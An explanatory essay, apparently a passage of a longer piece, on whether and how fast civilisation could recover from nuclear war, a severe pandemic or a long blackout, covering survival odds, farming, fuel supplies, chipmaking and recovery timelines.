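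In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that university scientists generally expect severe cooling while those at the weapons laboratories doubt it, and argues that institutional interests have shaped their judgement. This is a reason to check the laboratories' work independently, but it is not evidence of how much fuel a modern city contains. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

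Reisner and colleagues simulated only the smallest war in the table. The largest uses about 300 times as much explosive power, so even if their result is right, it offers little reassurance about a war that size. Nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer, which is far fewer than the famine would cause.

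### A pandemic and a long blackout

A pandemic could kill billions of people without damaging buildings or the climate. Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched the collapse of civilisation, considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity. No natural pandemic on record has killed so large a share of the world's people, so the most likely cause would be an engineered pathogen.

She thinks the four billion survivors would keep food, water and power running in at least some regions. Other researchers expect a collapse at this death toll or a lower one, because modern supply chains have little slack. One expert told her that some specialists think the economy would collapse if 40 per cent of people were dead or not working, though she found no written source for this. Fear of infection could keep many healthy people at home, so a less deadly disease might also reach that threshold.

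A long loss of electricity would kill fewer people at first. In 1859 a solar storm sent strong currents through telegraph lines, and a similar storm today could damage the large transformers that power grids need. A 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that such a storm would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years, depending largely on the supply of spare transformers.

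Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and reconnecting the last customers took about eleven months, even with crews and equipment from the mainland. If whole continents lost power, there would be much less outside help, and transformer factories need electricity too. Many people could die as water pumps and refrigerators failed. But most machines and skills would survive a blackout of a year or two, and farmland would be unharmed, so recovery should be much easier than after a nuclear winter.

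### Would enough people survive?

Rodriguez judges how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation after three levels of destruction.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

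She thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only once the population falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. One of her reasons is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in eight groups of a million, each with the same 99 per cent chance of dying out, it would be 92 per cent, although a group that large seems much less likely to die out.

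A long winter would affect all the groups, so their fates would not be fully independent, but it would affect some less than others. In the nuclear famine models, Australia and New Zealand lose far less food than most countries.

Luke Kemp, who studies past collapses, compares civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb, so they can no longer use their ancestors' simpler methods. Some stranded explorers did die where local people lived well. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition, for example, starved or fell ill in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But by Rodriguez's estimate, between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves with little help from industry. Leftover food and supplies would give other survivors between a year and a decade to learn.

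### Would farming and states return?

People in several parts of the world began farming independently after the climate became warmer and more stable about 11,700 years ago. This suggests that farming would return wherever the climate allowed it. Farming might never disappear, since survivors would already have domesticated plants and animals, and seed vaults hold older crop varieties that farmers can replant each year.

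*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) reviews evidence on how long prehistoric populations took to recover from declines and to establish agriculture. In radiocarbon data covering 30,000 years, most populations that declined needed 100 to 500 years to recover, and the slowest took about 2,000. Populations that had declined often recovered faster, which is a bad sign for the modern world because it has had few such declines. In the Near East, the transition from the first attempts at farming to established agriculture took about 2,000 years.

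States almost always arose in places that already had farming. In 23 regional histories, societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from early farming villages into complex states. China, Europe and the Americas developed such states largely independently, so Jehn considers this step fairly likely to happen again. Survivors would also remember what courts, taxes and elections are, though it is hard to say how much time that would save.

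Good farming methods do not need modern industry. Rodriguez, drawing on *The Knowledge*, a book by Lewis Dartnell about rebuilding civilisation, describes how farmers could rotate crops and fertilise their fields with manure, wood ash and crushed bones. If they also had simple machinery, each farm worker could feed five other people, about as many as after Britain's agricultural revolution. Those five could then work as smiths, teachers or engineers.

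A damaged climate is the most serious obstacle at this stage. Soot would clear within about ten years, but warming from greenhouse gases could last for hundreds of thousands of years. Rodriguez published this draft more than two years after writing it, warning that parts of it were probably wrong and saying that she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. But a collapse would stop most emissions, and farmers could move towards the poles, so only very severe warming would be likely to end farming everywhere.

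### Would industry return?

The Industrial Revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If it needed a rare combination of coal, high wages, science and suitable institutions, survivors of a collapse might wait a very long time for another. But the fact that it began only once is weak evidence that industrialisation is rare, because the new methods spread abroad before other countries had time to invent them independently.

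Song China may also have come close to an industrial revolution. Between 960 and 1127, it had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, and it made far more iron than before. The growth ended with the dynasty in the thirteenth century. Historians disagree about whether China was unlucky or lacked something essential to industrialise.

Survivors would have an advantage over Song China and eighteenth-century Britain, because they would know that industry is possible and could study examples of its products. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate. Examples alone may not be enough, since Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for more than a thousand years without being able to make comparable concrete,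 though they had no detailed manual for it.

Metal would be easier to get than it was the first time. Mining companies have used up many of the richest ores, but the refined metal is now in buildings, vehicles and landfill sites, and survivors could melt it down. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators.

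Fuel is harder to replace, because people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. But plenty of coal remains near the surface. North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. The American government estimates that the country has roughly 430 billion tonnes of minable coal, about three tenths of it suitable for surface mining. If survivors could extract half of that surface coal, it would last more than 1,000 years at Britain's 1850 rate, or about 80 years at the world's 1900 rate.

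Location could be a bigger problem than quantity. Coal in Wyoming is no use to survivors in New Zealand unless someone can ship it there. Australia is better placed, because it does relatively well in the famine models and has large deposits near the surface. The reserves will also shrink if people keep mining them, so survivors of a collapse in 200 years might have much less coal to use.

Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil, but it needs a lot of land. Suppose a hectare of woodland yields 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, and 4 tonnes of wood make a tonne of charcoal. Replacing the coal that Britain mined in 1850 would then take 40 million hectares, almost twice the area of Great Britain. A crowded country could not spare that much land, but a small population surrounded by abandoned farmland might be able to.

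Water and wind could provide electricity. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, according to Rodriguez. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average American about 90,000, so windmills alone would not support modern living standards for many people. Dams produce far more, and survivors might be able to repair some of them.

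Lack of fuel would therefore probably slow reindustrialisation without preventing it. Dry wood, rivers and surface coal could support a modest industrial economy, but energy would cost more than it did in nineteenth-century Britain, which would leave less for research. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery, or perhaps a few, but is much less sure there are enough for many.

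### What would it take to make an advanced chip again?

A society with steel, railways and electric light would still be a long way from making advanced chips. Each step in chipmaking depends on other industries.

| Step | What must exist first |
|---|---|
| Purifying silicon | Quartz mines, electric furnaces, chlorine chemistry and precise distillation |
| Making wafers | Very pure crucibles, accurate temperature control, fine saws and polishing machines |
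| Printing the circuit | Precision lenses or mirrors, special light sources and light-sensitive chemicals |
| Adding and removing layers | Vacuum pumps, ultra-pure gases and acids, and machines that fire charged atoms into the silicon |
| Keeping out dust and impurities | Fine air filters, purified water and steady electricity |
| Designing and testing | Computers, design software and electron microscopes |

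Some of these depend on chips. Engineers use computers to design modern processors, and chips control the machines that make those processors. Engineers originally avoided this circular dependence by starting with simple devices. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its designers laid it out largely by hand. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with 1,200 transistors in his family's garage, though he used second-hand equipment and ready-made silicon wafers.

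Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 25 doublings from that first microprocessor. At two years per doubling, repeating that growth would take about 50 years, as it did originally. Survivors might go faster because they would know which methods had worked. But the original industry could sell to a growing world market, and its suppliers already existed or grew alongside it.

Salvaged chips would help at first, since survivors could use them to run machines and design new circuits. But they could also delay a new chip industry. A working processor from an old phone would be millions of times more complex than anything a rebuilt factory could make in its early years, so few customers would buy new chips until the old ones had worn out. By then, people might have forgotten how to use the design software.

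Written instructions would leave out much of what chipmakers know. Companies keep their manufacturing recipes secret, so public libraries would not have copies. Even the companies do not fully understand their own processes. Intel has long copied its processes from one factory to the next as exactly as possible, because engineers cannot be sure which small differences will ruin chips.

Other industries have had similar trouble. In the 2000s the American government tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. Few records remained and most of the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material had faults, and they eventually discovered that the original had relied on an impurity whose importance the earlier workers had not known. The sociologist Harry Collins found in the early 1970s that no laboratory he studied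 had built a new kind of laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

The more people a disaster killed, the more likely such skills would be to disappear. If 100 people in the world understand a process and a disaster kills half of humanity at random, about 50 of them will survive. If it kills 99 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will survive. If only one does, that person might be on a different continent from the factory that uses the process.

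Stored software could also become unusable, because hard disks and memory chips can lose their data within years or decades and programs need compatible computers to run. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored a copy of a vast amount of public code in an Arctic mine, on film designed to last 1,000 years. Survivors could read the film with a lens, but they would need working computers to use most of the code.

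The population would also have to be large enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that making advanced chips takes a million specialists, including those at suppliers, and that a society can spare one person in 500 for this work. It would then need 500 million people. If 50 million people survived and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, reaching 500 million would take about 230 years. Simpler chips would need fewer people and could return much sooner.

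The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that productive societies rely on skills, machines and institutions that fit together closely, so a disaster can reduce output by much more than the direct damage. Chipmaking is a good example of this interdependence.

### How long might recovery take, and how likely is it?

The two published estimates below both start from a world of hunter-gatherers, which is worse than most catastrophes would probably leave.

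| Estimate | Years to return to modern technology |
|---|---|
| Jehn | About 5,000, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500 |
| Rodriguez, best guess | 100 to 3,700 |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic guess | 1,000 to 33,000 |

Jehn estimates about 2,000 years for farming to develop, 2,500 for complex states and 500 for industry. These are typical times from history under good conditions, with little allowance for what survivors could learn from books or ruins. If farming and states survived, only the 500 years for industry would remain. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could learn from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors with good libraries but no such countries to learn from might need between 50 and 500 years.

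Rodriguez treats industrialisation as a chance event that happens, on average, 10,000 years after farming begins. The probability that it has not happened after t years is e^(−t/10,000), which gives a 90 per cent range of about 500 to 30,000 years. In her pessimistic version, she assumes that industry had only a 10 per cent chance of arriving as early as it did, which raises the average wait to 90,000 years. She then guesses that surviving knowledge and equipment would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster.

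She also puts the odds of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. From the time that the genus *Homo* has survived, she estimates a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, which comes to about 0.01 per cent over a century and nearly 4 per cent over 33,000 years. She assumes that humanity will recover unless a natural disaster destroys it first. This leaves out permanent damage to the climate, a new nuclear war and the possibility that industry never returns, so 97 per cent is too high for a lower limit.

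The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord also think recovery is likely. Jehn is more cautious. He expects a return to pre-industrial society within a few thousand years but calls anything beyond that quite uncertain. His caution seems justified, because states have formed many times in history but industry has begun only once.

In his work on existential risk, Bostrom distinguishes a delay, however long, from permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have. Stagnation covers three cases: a collapse with no recovery, a permanent plateau, and an endless series of collapses and recoveries. On this view, a collapse that set technology back by 5,000 years would not be an existential catastrophe.

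In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues compare four broad futures. Civilisation could stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change radically through new technology, or expand into space. A catastrophe could lead to any of the other three if survivors recovered.

A rebuilt civilisation could also rebuild nuclear weapons and collapse again. Suppose, for illustration, that each industrial civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing before it becomes secure, and that survivors recover from a collapse 95 per cent of the time. The chance of eventually reaching security is then 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.95), or 95 per cent. If survivors recover only 70 per cent of the time, it falls to 77 per cent. The true chance of reaching security would probably fall with each collapse, as people used up more of the accessible fuel, though survivors might also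 learn to avoid the mistakes that caused the last one.

### Would progress regain its former speed?

Survivors could progress very fast while catching up, as postwar Japan did. Unlike Japan, they would have to learn from books and wreckage instead of from a working industry abroad, but they would still avoid many dead ends.

Improving on today's technology would be harder than recovering it, since each improvement in chips has taken more researchers than the last. A rebuilt world of 500 million people might eventually match today's chips but then improve them slowly, because it would have far fewer potential researchers. If 50 million people survived, regaining a population of 8 billion would take about 500 years at 1 per cent growth a year, or 250 years at 2 per cent, which is close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown.

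AI could reduce the number of people needed if survivors could make enough chips to run it. Copies of today's open-weight models might also survive on scattered computers, and people could learn from them for some years after a collapse. But most of those computers would probably fail long before anyone could replace them, so the next generation would again have to rely on books.
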